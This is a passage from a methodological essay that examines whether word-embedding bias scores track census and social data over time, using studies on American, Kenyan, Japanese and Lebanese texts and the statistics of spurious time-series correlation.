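The chart for women averages over the jobs that have census figures in all nine decades and appear often enough in all nine embeddings. The average score is negative in every decade, between about −0.065 and −0.03. Garg and colleagues describe a steady rise from the 1950s to the 1990s that tracks women's growing share of these jobs.

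Scores changed less steadily in the earlier decades. With the workforce held constant, the decade terms put scores in the 1930s 0.012 above those in the 1920s and 0.015 above those in the 1950s. The drop from the 1930s to the 1950s is about two-thirds as large as the whole upward shift from the 1950s to the 1990s, and it can't reflect changes in women's share of the jobs because that share is held constant.

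The chart has two vertical axes, one for scores and one for percentage differences, and how close the lines look depends on how the axes line up. Garg and colleagues aligned them using a regression across all decades to convert one scale into the other, but the conversion depends on which quantity the regression predicts.

The pooled model predicts scores from workforce figures, and on its line a difference of 0.01 in the score corresponds to about 40 points of percentage difference. A line that predicts workforce figures from scores has a slope of r²/b, where b is the slope of the first line, and on that line 0.01 corresponds to only about 9 points. The two conversions would agree if the correlation were perfect, but with an r² of 0.236 they differ by a factor of more than four.

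The chart seems to use the second conversion. In the SVD version, 40 points span about the same height as 0.04 on the score axis, but they would correspond to only 0.013 in the pooled SVD model. If the axis used the pooled model's scale, the workforce line would look much flatter than the score line.

The second conversion fits the claim of a constant scale better. It converts the modelled rise of 0.032 in the average score since the 1950s into 30 points of percentage difference, fairly close to the actual rise. A given score would then predict nearly the same percentage difference in the 1950s and the 1990s. The predictions would be poor in both decades, with a typical error of about 48 points, or 24 percentage points in the share of women.

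The right conversion depends on where the scatter comes from. If the census figures poorly reflect what writers of the time saw and read about, that error flattens the fitted line. The true slope is then steeper than 0.000236, and the growth in women's employment could account for much more of the rise. If the scatter comes mainly from the scores, because of ambiguous words and small amounts of text, the pooled slope is about right and most of the rise has another source. I think the second explanation is closer to the truth because many job words have other common uses, but the pooled data are not enough to tell.

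Gillani and Levy (2019), in *Simple dynamic word embeddings for mapping perceptions in the public sphere*, redrew the lines for women and for Asian workers to compare them with scores from their own model. They standardised each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives every line the same average and spread, so a score that changed ten times too much would appear to match just as well as one that changed by the right amount. They too judged the match by eye and did not report a correlation coefficient.

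The shaded bands on the charts by Garg and colleagues come from resampling the jobs, and show how much each average depends on which jobs are in the list. They don't provide the missing test of whether two lines with nine points each could rise together by coincidence, a problem known as spurious correlation.

Garg and colleagues concede that texts from, say, 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes of the time, but they describe the match with census figures as a "positive control", a check that a method responds to something known to be there. The significant fits within each decade do provide that check. The trend charts add less support than they appear to, because most of the rise may come from a shift in the scale.

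### Following the same jobs over time

A better test of change would follow each job separately. If scores respond to the workforce, a job that women entered quickly should move towards the women's words faster than a job they entered slowly. Garg and colleagues did not test this, but Jiang (2025) did. *The Cultural Devaluation of Feminized Work* includes the test in a study of whether occupations lose prestige when people come to associate them with women.

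Jiang trained two new sets of embeddings for each decade from 1900 to 2019. One set uses about 126 billion words of American English from Google Books, as five-word sequences. The other uses about a billion words from COHA and a companion corpus of contemporary American English. Jiang measured bias with a version of the cosine score. The study covers 238 occupations, more than three times as many as the pooled model of Garg and colleagues.

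The analysis is a two-way fixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

score of job i in decade t = β × (women's share of job i in decade t) + αᵢ + γₜ

The term αᵢ accounts for everything about a job that never changes, such as a second meaning of its title. The term γₜ accounts for anything that changes all jobs' scores by the same amount in a given decade, including a shift of the whole scale. The coefficient β therefore shows whether a job's score rose more than average when its share of women also rose more than average.

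On the whole, the scores moved with the workforce. This is better evidence than the trend charts that scores can reflect changes in the workforce, because a drift common to all words cannot produce it. But when Jiang divided the occupations into five groups by wage, the statistically significant effects were mostly in the low- and middle-paid groups, and the effect in the best-paid group was close to zero. Allowing for a lag of up to three decades made no difference, and lags of four or five decades gave similar results.

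Jiang gives the example of architects. Women's share of the occupation rose from 9.5 per cent in 1980 to 28.2 per cent in 2010, but the score moved slightly towards men, from −0.09 in the 1990s to −0.12 in the 2010s. A change this small in one word's score could easily be noise. Medical science professors and instructors are a more striking case. They still scored on the men's side in the 1980s, although women by then made up over 70 per cent of the group, up from 10.7 per cent in 1950.

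Jiang attributes the gap to stereotypes changing more slowly than the workforce. Most architects are still men, and in professions such as law, the women who entered are concentrated in the lower ranks, while the public image of the job is based on people in senior positions. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the scores are a better record of stereotypes than of employment. But it is hard to check without surveys from the period, and the same pattern could arise if, for example, books kept discussing well-known architects of the past.

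Jiang finds that before the civil rights laws of the 1960s, women mostly entered low-paid occupations, such as bank telling and bookkeeping, and the scores of these jobs changed accordingly. From the 1970s women moved into well-paid professions, whose scores hardly changed. Given this pattern, we would expect the average score to rise more slowly after 1970, but in the pooled model of Garg and colleagues, the decade terms jump most between the 1960s and the 1970s and rise again by the 1990s. The two studies use different texts and job lists, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the calculation that much of the rise in the average came from a shift affecting all jobs.

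### Asian and Hispanic workers

Garg and colleagues made similar charts for Asian Americans, in the paper, and Hispanic Americans, in the appendix. They read both charts as showing that the average score moved with the average percentage difference. They did not publish decade-by-decade fits or a pooled model for either group, so these charts lack the supporting evidence that the chart for women has.

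The changes in the workforce are small in absolute terms. The Hispanic chart's scale runs from −97.5 to −82.5, which corresponds to the average job being about 1 to 9 per cent Hispanic, counting only Hispanic and White workers.

Immigration complicates these trends. Women were about half of the population throughout the century, but the Asian and Hispanic populations grew much faster than the White population. This growth raises a group's share in nearly every job, even if its members do the same kinds of work as before.

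Suppose there are 5 Asian workers for every 1,000 White workers in the whole economy, 10 per 1,000 among cooks and 2 per 1,000 among lawyers. Immigration then multiplies the Asian workforce by six, and the new arrivals take up jobs in the same proportions as the Asian workers already there. The figures become 30, 60 and 12. The average percentage difference goes up, although no job has become more typical of Asian workers.

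For any job, one can separate the two influences exactly by taking logarithms. Let Aⱼ and Wⱼ be the numbers of Asian and White workers in job j, and A and W their numbers in the whole workforce. Then

log( Aⱼ / Wⱼ ) = log( A / W ) + log( (Aⱼ / A) / (Wⱼ / W) )

The first term on the right is the relative size of the two groups, which is the same for every job. The second term measures whether Asian workers are more concentrated in the job than White workers are. Only the second term depends on which jobs a group does, so only it relates to occupational stereotypes in the usual sense. In the example, the first term rises by log 6, or about 1.8, and the second does not change for any job.

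Population growth can also affect the text. As a community grows, writers mention more people called Chen or Kim, and more often in ordinary settings, including at work. The surnames may then move closer to job words of all kinds. Both lines on the chart would rise for the same reason, and their agreement would show that the embeddings reflect the group's size or visibility, but not necessarily beliefs about which jobs its members do.

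The snapshot results give some support to this explanation. The Google News scores are only weakly related to the share of Asian workers in each job, so a close match between the averages is unlikely to come from information about particular jobs. However, the COHA embeddings differ from the Google News embeddings, and a decade-by-decade comparison for Asian workers might show a stronger relationship.

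Garg and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They warn that immigration drastically changes each group's share of the population, that this may interact with stereotypes and occupation figures, and that their straight-line models may not capture the relationship. For the same reason, they consider the intercepts in the ethnic snapshots hard to interpret. They also link changes in the adjectives associated with Asian surnames to the wave of immigration that followed the 1965 Immigration and Nationality Act.

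As a safeguard, they redrew the main charts with log-odds in place of percentage differences, and the results looked much the same. For ethnic groups, the log-odds are the left-hand side of the equation above. Log-odds keep very small shares from bunching at the bottom of the scale, which is useful when nearly every job is over 90 per cent White. But the log-odds still include the term for population size, and their average over all jobs rises one for one with that term.

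Subtracting log(A/W) from each decade's average would remove that term, and the census data that Garg and colleagues used contain the necessary numbers. A regression like Jiang's, with a term for each decade, would also remove any drift shared by all the scores. Women's trend needs the same correction to a lesser degree, because their share of the whole workforce grew even though their share of the population did not.

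## Do other texts, countries and languages show the same agreement?

Researchers have computed similar scores from court decisions, newspapers, school textbooks and books in other languages, and most report that the scores fit what happened in society. Some of the matches are closer than any Garg and colleagues found within a single decade. But only two of the studies that follow scores over time compare them with workforce data. One uses US court decisions and the other uses Japanese publications, and only the Japanese study makes the comparison job by job.

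### One average per period

The closest match is in American case law. Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, used 6.7 million state court decisions and divided the past century into five-year periods. For each period, Baker Gillis measured how strongly employment words were associated with men and family words with women, then regressed the strength of each association on women's percentage of the labour force minus men's. Both associations weakened as women's share grew. The R-squared was 0.878 for employment words and 0.868 for family words, with p-values of about 1 and 3 in a billion.

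The paper does not give the number of points, but the results imply it. For a straight line fitted to n points,

t = √( (n − 2) × R² / (1 − R²) )

An R-squared of 0.878 with 20 points, the number of five-year slices in a century, gives a t of 11.4 and almost exactly the published p-value. A p-value calculated this way treats the slices as independent, so it is far too small if the two series merely share a trend.

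Baker Gillis uses one labour-force figure per slice for all jobs together, so the comparison cannot show whether the scores associate the right jobs with women. R-squared also doesn't support the paper's claim that bias fell "at about the same rate" as women entered the workforce, because halving every score would leave R-squared unchanged. After 1980 the employment words scored close to zero, leaning slightly towards women, although women were still a minority of the labour force.

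The result here depends heavily on which words are used. Baker Gillis first combined two standard lists, eight employment words from Caliskan and colleagues and the gender words of Garg and colleagues. The employment words leaned towards men by 0.03, but a subset of them leaned towards women by 0.013. Both figures are small compared with the typical spread of 0.074 among the 20,000 most common words in the court decisions. Baker Gillis concluded that hand-picked lists are not a robust test for gender bias.

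The replacement lists come from the court decisions. Baker Gillis separated sentences that mentioned men from those that mentioned women, found the 250 words most typical of each set, and grouped these 500 words by theme. All the employment words came from the men's 250 and all the family words from the women's. With the new lists, employment leaned towards men by 0.19 and family towards women by 0.22, and every word leaned the same way as the rest of its list.

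That consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the method selects words that appear with one gender, and those words then turn out to lie close to that gender's words. Baker Gillis also describes rebuilding the word lists for every five-year slice. If the scores use those separate lists, part of the trend may come from changes in which words are listed.

Pair, Vicas and colleagues (2021) used a similar design for Kenya in *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders Over 20 Years*. They trained embeddings on text from 1998 to 2019 in the *Daily Nation*, the country's most widely read newspaper. Their score measures whether words such as "president", "manager" and "governor" lie closer to words for women or words for men. They compared it with women's percentage of seats in parliament minus men's, which is political rather than workforce data.

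With three years of text per embedding, which implies seven data points, the correlation was 0.894 (p = 0.0067). Using word2vec instead of GloVe to train the embeddings gave 0.844. With a separate embedding for each year, the correlation fell to 0.737. The 22 yearly data points add less evidence than their number suggests, because seats change hands mainly at general elections and many years repeat the same figure. The figure rose most sharply between 2012 and 2013, after a new constitution had set aside 47 seats for women.

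Pair and colleagues also had a survey of attitudes from the same period, which Garg and colleagues lacked for occupations. The Afrobarometer survey asked Kenyans whether women should have the same chance of being elected as men, or whether men make better leaders. Between 2005 and 2017, the percentage who strongly agreed that men make better leaders grew among both men and women, so attitudes moved in the opposite direction from the scores. Pair and colleagues concluded that the embeddings had tracked actual political representation, not attitudes towards it.

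When parliament has more women, reporters have more women leaders to write about, whatever anyone thinks of them. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the journalists' attitudes improved while the public's worsened, although that is possible, since one newspaper may not represent the whole country. Other measures from the same newspaper support the simpler explanation. In the yearly embeddings, words for housework and childcare moved further towards women. Sentences around the names of women leaders also became more negative relative to those around men's names, although the program that rated them agreed with human ratings only 59 per cent of the time. Without the survey, the correlation of 0.894 could easily have been mistaken for evidence that Kenyans had become more accepting of women in power.

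### Eighteen Japanese occupations

Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, come closest to repeating the American comparison. They trained a separate embedding for each year from 1900 to 1999 on Japanese books and magazines, and left out 1999 because its quality was poor. They compared cosine scores for 18 occupations with national census figures for the percentage of women in each.

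Across all occupations and years, the correlation was 0.364 (p = 0.001), which is good evidence of some relation in a very different language. The r-squared of 0.13 is near the bottom of the range that Garg and colleagues found in single American decades. The correlation does not show that the bias scores followed changes over time, although Sakai and colleagues say that the scores mirrored demographic shifts "to a meaningful extent".

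The reason is that they pooled all the occupations and years. Let x be the percentage of women in occupation j in year t, and s its score. The quantity that determines the sign of a pooled correlation then splits into two parts:

Σ (xⱼₜ − x̄)(sⱼₜ − s̄) = Σ (x̄ⱼ − x̄)(s̄ⱼ − s̄) + Σ (xⱼₜ − x̄ⱼ)(sⱼₜ − s̄ⱼ)

where x̄ and s̄ are averages over everything, x̄ⱼ and s̄ⱼ are averages for one occupation, and each sum runs over all pairs of occupation and year. The first part on the right compares occupations with one another. The second compares each occupation with itself at other times, and only this part concerns change.

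A made-up example shows that the pooled correlation can be high even when scores don't track changes over time. Suppose that geisha are all women in three successive censuses, while women's share of lawyers rises from 1 to 2 to 3 per cent. Over the same period, the score for "geisha" falls from 0.10 to 0.09 to 0.08 and the score for "lawyer" falls from −0.10 to −0.11 to −0.12. The lawyers' score moves in the wrong direction, but the pooled correlation across the six points is above 0.99 because geisha score so much higher than lawyers throughout.

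Both occupations are on the real list, and they have the highest and lowest average scores. Many of the others are jobs such as ship captain, stonemason and carpenter, so "geisha" could account for much of the correlation. Sakai and colleagues removed words like "housewife" from their list of home words because such words specify a gender by definition. They describe geisha as an occupation defined as female, but they kept it in the occupational comparison and do not report the correlation without it.

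Sakai and colleagues also calculated a separate correlation for each occupation, which isolates the changes over time, and found that none was statistically significant. They don't report the values, and the appendix charts each occupation's scores without the census figures. The lack of significance is weak evidence either way because each occupation has so few data points. The census broke occupations down by gender only from about 1940, and the figures for 1985, 1990 and 1995 are missing, so no occupation has more than nine points. The pooled result implies about 80 points in total, or four or five per occupation. With nine points, a correlation must exceed 0.67 to be significant at the usual level, and with five it must exceed 0.88.

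The signs of the 18 correlations would still have been informative. If the scores were unrelated to the workforce and the occupations were independent, 14 or more would be positive by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. But a drift that raised all the scores while women's employment grew could produce the same result. The first four decades of the Japanese scores also have no occupational census figures to check them against.

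### Turning points and long declines

Sudden historical changes allow a different kind of test of the scores. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the American-led occupation introduced votes for women, constitutional equality and new labour protections within about two years. If the scores reflect events like these, their trend might change direction at that point instead of continuing steadily.

Sakai and colleagues tested this with 551 words about work, 35 about politics and 85 about the home. They fitted

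score in year t = a + b × t + D × (c + d × t)

where D is 0 before 1945 and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the yearly change before 1945, and d shows how much the yearly change differs afterwards. In the table, the changes are in ten-thousandths of a point, and positive numbers mean movement towards women.

| Words | Yearly change, 1900–1944 | Yearly change, 1946–1998 | Difference (d) | p-value of the difference |
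|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | −1.7 | +1.6 | +3.3 | 0.00004 |
| Politics | −2.7 | +2.3 | +5.0 | 0.000004 |
| Home | −0.8 | +0.5 | +1.4 | 0.09 |

Words for work and politics shifted towards men before the war and towards women after it. The postwar shift roughly cancelled the earlier one, leaving aside any jump in 1945. For words about the home, neither the prewar nor the postwar trend was significant, and nor was the difference between them. Sakai and colleagues see this as consistent with reforms that targeted public life and left domestic roles largely alone.

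The p-values make the contrast with the home words look clearer than it is, because the home scores bend the same way by a smaller amount. If the series are independent, the published p-values imply that the bends for work and home differ by about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 2, and those for politics and home by about 2.8. The appendix repeats the analysis with later starting dates for the postwar period, and the bend for home is also significant with most starting dates between 1953 and the early 1980s. Home words then moved further towards women, as did work and politics words, so some of the movement may be common to all kinds of words.

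The timing is also uncertain. A postwar period that runs from 1946 to 1998 includes any later rise, so a significant result for it doesn't rule out a delayed effect, although Sakai and colleagues argue that it does. Their appendix suggests that much of the rise came later. For work words, the yearly change is 1.6 if the period starts in 1946, 2.4 if it starts in 1955 and 4.3 if it starts in 1967.

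This part of the study does not compare the scores with outside figures, and the one political statistic it mentions fits them poorly. Women held about 10 per cent of the seats in Japan's lower house, a share that had barely changed since 1946, yet politics words moved furthest towards women after the war. In the Kenyan newspaper, by contrast, the leadership score rose along with the number of women in parliament. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the reforms, women's growing participation and wider cultural change.

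The longest series comes from *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019), which used Hamilton and colleagues' 20 embeddings of English-language books, one for each decade from 1800 to 2000. Career and science words were more closely associated with men, and family and arts words with women. The average size of these four associations fell from 0.054 to 0.019, and the series has no turning point to test.

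Jones and colleagues regressed the scores on time alone. They compare the decline with public opinion only in words, saying it "roughly mirrors social sentiments". The surveys they cite start in the second half of the twentieth century, so they cannot confirm the trend for most of the period. The word lists are also a problem over such a long span, because the science list contains "Einstein" and "NASA", which cannot have had their present meaning in books from 1800.

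Jones and colleagues based one prediction on outside evidence that American women have moved into paid jobs much faster than men have taken on housework. They expected women's association with careers to grow faster than men's association with family. It grew more slowly in their estimates, at 0.0016 per decade compared with 0.0021 for men and family, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). The overall decline agrees with the general direction of history, but this more specific comparison does not support the idea that the scores followed what men and women did.

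Jones and colleagues also point out that even an unbiased observer's writing would show some of the same decline. If more scientists are women, an accurate book about scientists will mention more women. The Kenyan results suggest that this matters in practice, because the scores there followed the facts while attitudes moved the other way.

Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni (2025), in *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings*, studied two Lebanese newspapers, one covering 1933 to 2009 and the other 1974 to 2011, with an embedding for each year. Arabic has masculine and feminine forms of most job titles, so a score like the one for "nurse" in English would partly measure grammar. They first derived a gender direction, g, from pairs such as "woman" and "man", and then calculated

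score = |cos(m, g)| − |cos(f, g)|

where m and f are the vectors for the masculine and feminine forms of a job title. A positive score means that the masculine form leans further towards men than the feminine form leans towards women. They also estimated the direction that represents grammatical gender and removed it, which changed the results only slightly.

The score for nurses leaned towards women almost throughout. The score for engineers leaned clearly towards men in the mid-1960s and 1970s but was balanced or leaned towards women by the end of the century. The score for doctors leaned towards men by 0.2 to 0.5 from the early 1950s to the mid-1960s, was close to neutral around 1970, leaned towards men again until the early 1990s, and then leaned towards women for part of the 2000s.

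Mourad and colleagues did not test these changes against workforce data, which they say are scarce in the Arab world. They say existing research corroborates their results, including evidence that women have preferred biological to mathematical sciences. That preference would fit the shift for doctors, but not the similar one for engineers. A verbal comparison like this is hard to fail, because with dozens of jobs and decades of fluctuating scores, some scores will match almost any account.

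The choice between near-synonyms can also change the scores. In a collection of online news from the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, one Arabic word for "doctor" leaned towards women and another towards men, perhaps because the second is also an academic title. A researcher's choice of word would therefore affect whether the scores agree with the number of women in medicine.

### Comparing places instead of dates

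Comparing countries avoids the problem that two series can match just because both rise over time. Other factors can still produce a match, since neighbouring countries can resemble each other and rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways at once.

Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, used Twitter posts from 99 countries and proposed that biases in embeddings could reveal real gender gaps in the cultures that produced the text. Their follow-up is titled *Gender Gaps Correlate with Gender Bias in Social Media Word Embeddings*. Napp (2023) used embeddings from more than 70 countries to compare how strongly each associates men with careers and science, and women with family and the arts. These studies concern broad inequalities between societies, so a match would not show that a bias score can identify who held a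 particular job.

Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, collected 1,255 English-language textbooks from 34 countries, totalling 37 million words. Only ten countries had the 1.5 million words they took as the minimum for a reliable embedding, and they found patterns hard to discern even among those ten. They therefore trained their main embedding on all the books together, and others on groups of countries.

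To compare books with outside data, Crawfurd and colleagues used a simpler measure, the percentage of a book's gendered words that are female. This share was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation on an index of women's legal and economic rights, after adjusting for national income and each book's subject, grade and length. It was also higher in countries where more girls attended secondary school and more women sat in parliament. When the researchers included all six outside measures in one model, which left 20 countries, only secondary schooling remained significant.

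Textbooks with more words for women tend to come from countries where women have more rights, but this result is based on word counts, not bias scores. The pattern was less clear in the embeddings, where work words were associated with men about as strongly in books from richer countries as in books from poorer ones. The association was weaker in books from sub-Saharan Africa than in those from Australia, Britain and the United States.

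### How the match depends on the design

The table groups the results by what each study compared. Where a paper reports r, the table gives its square.

| Comparison | Study | Outside data | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average per period | Baker Gillis | Women's share of the labour force | 20 | r² of 0.88 and 0.87 |
| One average per period | Pair and colleagues | Women's share of parliamentary seats | 7 (three-year) or 22 (yearly) | r² of 0.80 and 0.71 (three-year), 0.54 (yearly) |
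| Jobs and years pooled | Sakai and colleagues | Women's share of 18 occupations | About 80 | r² of 0.13 |
| Each job over time | Sakai and colleagues | Women's share of the occupation | At most 9 per job | None significant, no values given |
| Trend in scores only | Sakai and colleagues | None | 98 years | Reversal for work and politics, weaker for home |
| Trend in scores only | Jones and colleagues | None | 20 decades | Decline in all four subjects |
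| Trend in scores only | Mourad and colleagues | None | Yearly scores, 1930s to 2011 | Varies by job |
| Countries at one date | Crawfurd and colleagues | Women's rights, schooling and other measures | 20 to 29 countries | Related to word counts, not tested for bias scores |

The highest values all come from comparisons that reduce each period to a single average. The only new study to compare individual jobs with census data has a much lower value, similar to those for the American decades with the weakest agreement, and that value mixes differences between jobs with changes over time. None of these studies repeats Jiang's test of whether scores changed most in the American occupations whose workforces changed most.

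## How much can a correlation across nine decades show?

On its own, a high correlation across nine decades shows little more than that two quantities moved in the same direction. Two figures that both rise over a century will be highly correlated even if they are unrelated. Statisticians have known about such spurious correlations for a hundred years. The problem most affects the close matches that are based on one average per period.

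### Church weddings and the death rate

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.95. By the usual formula, correlations between unrelated quantities with 46 data points have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so this one was more than six standard deviations from zero. Yule remarked that an enthusiast might credit both declines to the spread of scientific thinking, but that most people would agree the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense".

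The usual formula assumes that each year's value is independent of the others, but these values were not. The 46 points mostly reflect two long declines. The share of church weddings fell for years at a stretch, and the death rate was below its overall average only once in the first half of the period.

Yule illustrated the problem with two waves of equal length, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a whole cycle their correlation is zero. But a short stretch of a wave is nearly a straight line, so within almost any short stretch the correlation is close to 1 or −1. Historical data may cover only a short stretch of much longer movements.

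Yule also ran experiments with random numbers, using series of ten terms. If the terms are independent, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard deviation of 0.33. Yule then turned the random numbers into running totals, known as random walks. Across 600 pairs of unrelated random walks, the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.51, and nearly a third of them were above 0.6 or below −0.6.

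In another set of 600, each step tended to go in the same direction as the one before. Of the correlations, 37 per cent were above 0.9 or below −0.9, and values near zero were the least common. Women's share of American jobs probably resembles these smoother series more than a random walk, because it kept rising for decades.

### Longer series do not solve the problem

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, repeated this kind of experiment by computer. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 points each and tested every pair for a relation at the 5 per cent level. They should have found a significant relation in about five pairs by chance, but they found one in about 75.

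The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5, when it should have been 0.8. Granger and Newbold concluded that researchers with such data should require a t of about 11.2 instead of the usual 2. With 50 points, that raises the threshold correlation from 0.28 to 0.85. Adding independent noise to each walk, which makes it more like a bias score measured with error, still produced false alarms 64 per cent of the time.

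Phillips (1986) supplied the theory behind these results in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*. The t-statistic grows with both the correlation and √(n − 2). When observations are independent, the correlation between unrelated quantities shrinks as n grows, which offsets the growth of √(n − 2), but the correlation between unrelated random walks does not shrink, so t keeps growing. If the series are long enough, the test is almost certain to give a significant result even though they are unrelated (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009, *Spurious Regression*).

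The size of the correlation between two unrelated random walks barely depends on their length. Hassler and Hosseinkouchack (2021), in *Understanding nonsense correlation between (independent) random walks in finite samples*, simulated pairs of such walks and found an average absolute correlation of 0.42 with both 25 and 400 points. They explain this by the long spells in which two walks happen to move together. Over 25 steps, two walks have an 85 per cent chance of moving in the same direction, or in opposite directions, at least four times in a row. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "nonsense correlation"*, calculated that the standard deviation of the correlation stays near 0.5 however long the walks are.

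Training a separate embedding for every year would therefore not fix a trend comparison. It would give 90 points instead of nine, but if both series drift over time, the extra points would mainly make the p-value more misleading.

Comparing ranks instead of raw values does not help much either. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, found that Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations have standard deviations of 0.47 and 0.33 for long unrelated walks. With 2,000 points, the usual thresholds for significance are only ±0.044 and ±0.029. Permutation tests, which shuffle one series to see what chance alone would produce, fail for the same reason. Shuffling destroys the resemblance between neighbouring values, so the shuffled series are no longer a fair comparison.

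A correlation across nine decades can mislead because there are few points, neighbouring points resemble each other, or both series have a trend. Each problem needs a different correction. The trend charts for American jobs have no correlation coefficient, so the calculations below use an illustrative value of 0.90, which lies between the 0.89 for Kenyan leaders and the 0.94 for employment words in American court decisions.

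### Few points

Suppose that the nine decades are independent observations. The standard way to get a margin of error for a correlation is to convert it to

z = ½ × log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.90, z is 1.47. With nine points the standard error is 0.41, so the 95 per cent interval for z runs from 0.67 to 2.27. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.98.

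One quantity could account for between 34 and 96 per cent of the variation in the other (r-squared). This interval excludes zero, so if the decades were independent, the correlation would be good evidence of some relation but poor evidence that the relation is close.

### Neighbouring decades resemble each other

Data from neighboring decades are not independent, because most people who were working in 1950 were still working in 1960, and publishers kept many of the same writers. Lag-one autocorrelation measures this dependence as the correlation between each value and the next one in the same series.

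Let a be the lag-one autocorrelation of the bias scores and b that of the workforce figures. In the simplest model, values k decades apart have correlations of aᵏ and bᵏ, and for two unrelated series

variance of r ≈ (1/n) × (1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + …) = (1/n) × (1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

Independent observations would give a variance of about 1/n. The n points are therefore worth only

effective sample size = n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

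If a and b are both 0.7, the nine decades are equivalent to 9 × 0.51 / 1.49, or about three, independent points. With three points, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a correlation of 0.90 would be almost no evidence of a relationship.

Only the product of a and b matters, so autocorrelation in one series does no harm if the other has none. Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998), in *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, confirmed both points by simulation. When they paired a series of independent values with a strongly autocorrelated one, the false alarm rate stayed near 5 per cent. When both series had an autocorrelation of 0.75, it was about 30 per cent, whether the series had 100 points or 10,000. These series had no trend and were not random walks, so autocorrelation alone can produce false alarms.

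But the formula reduces the effective sample size too much for nine points, because it is an approximation for long series. At an autocorrelation of 0.9 it gives an effective size of less than one point, which makes no sense. As a check, the correlations between Yule's ten-point random walks have a standard deviation of 0.51, about what five independent points would give, even though a random walk is more autocorrelated than a series with a value of 0.7. A direct calculation for nine normally distributed points with an autocorrelation of 0.7 gives an effective size of about six. The 95 per cent interval around the correlation of 0.90 then runs from about 0.33 to 0.99, which is very wide but excludes zero.

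Ernst and Huang (2023), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation of two AR(1)*, derived formulas for series of this type that hold at any length, so researchers with few points do not need the approximation. But all these corrections require knowing the autocorrelation, and nine points are too few to estimate it well. Estimates from short series also tend to be too low, because values above the series' own average have to be balanced by values below it. Yule considered most statistical series far too short for the purpose and noted that few covered even a century.

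Granger and colleagues tested a standard correction that estimates the autocorrelation from the data. When the true autocorrelation was 0.75, the correction reduced false alarms from 31 to 8 per cent with 10,000 data points, but only from 29 to 17 per cent with 100. It would probably do worse with nine data points.

### A shared trend

A trend is the most serious of these problems for the bias scores, because both they and women's share of jobs rose over much of the century. Suppose that each series has a correlation of 0.9 with the date and that they have no other connection. Their correlation with each other is then the product of the two:

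0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

More decades of data would raise the correlation. Suppose each series rises by one unit per decade, with enough random variation around the line to give a correlation of 0.9 with time over nine decades. Over 18 decades with the same trend and variation, the correlation with time rises to 0.97 and the correlation between the two series rises to 0.95. Johansen's *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* (2007) shows that with straight-line trends, the correlation approaches 1 or −1 as the series get longer, regardless of how the movements around the trends are related.

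The partial correlation estimates what is left after allowing for the date. With x for the scores, y for the workforce figures and t for time, it is

partial r = ( r_xy − r_xt × r_yt ) / √( (1 − r_xt²) × (1 − r_yt²) )

Suppose that the scores and the workforce figures have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, and that the scores have a correlation of 0.90 with time and the workforce figures 0.95. The numerator is then 0.90 − 0.855, or 0.045, and the denominator is 0.136, so the partial correlation is about 0.33. The workforce figures accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the scores before the adjustment, but account for only 11 per cent of the variation around the trend.

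Even the 0.33 is very uncertain. With nine points, its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.84, assuming deviations from the trend are independent. It is also sensitive to small changes in the scores' correlation with time. If that correlation were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and if it were 0.94, the partial correlation would be 0.07. An unusual mix of texts in one decade could easily cause a change of that size.

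Two series that each rise or fall fairly steadily will move in the same direction about half the time, even if their directions are unrelated. A correlation of 0.90 between two steady trends is therefore not much stronger evidence than one correct prediction of a coin toss. The turning points and changes of pace could provide more evidence, but a single coefficient does not separate them from the general rise.

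### Taking out the trend

One remedy, called detrending, is to fit a straight line to each series and correlate the residuals, which are what is left after subtracting the line. This gives exactly the partial correlation above. It works if the trends are straight. If two unrelated series both rose slowly before 1950 and quickly afterwards, their residuals will have the same U shape and will again be highly correlated. Fitting curves instead of lines would remove the U, but each extra term uses up a degree of freedom, and there are only nine points.

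Detrending also fails if the series are random walks, which have no fixed line to return to. A line fitted to a random walk captures only the direction it happened to take, and the residuals still drift. Durlauf and Phillips (1988) analysed this mistake, which they call spurious detrending, in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*. With only nine points, it is very hard to tell a random walk from a line with noise around it.

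Another remedy, differencing, replaces each value with its change since the previous decade. A straight trend becomes the same change in every decade, which has no effect on a correlation. Random walks become independent steps, for which the usual test works. In the simulations of Granger and Newbold, differencing reduced false alarms from 76 to 8 per cent.

They also cite an extreme example from British economic data for 1947 to 1962. A regression of consumption on the money stock and another kind of spending had an adjusted R-squared of 0.99. When the same regression used yearly changes, this fell to −0.03, which is what one would expect if the explanatory figures were useless. (The adjustment subtracts a little for each explanatory variable, so the result can be slightly negative.)

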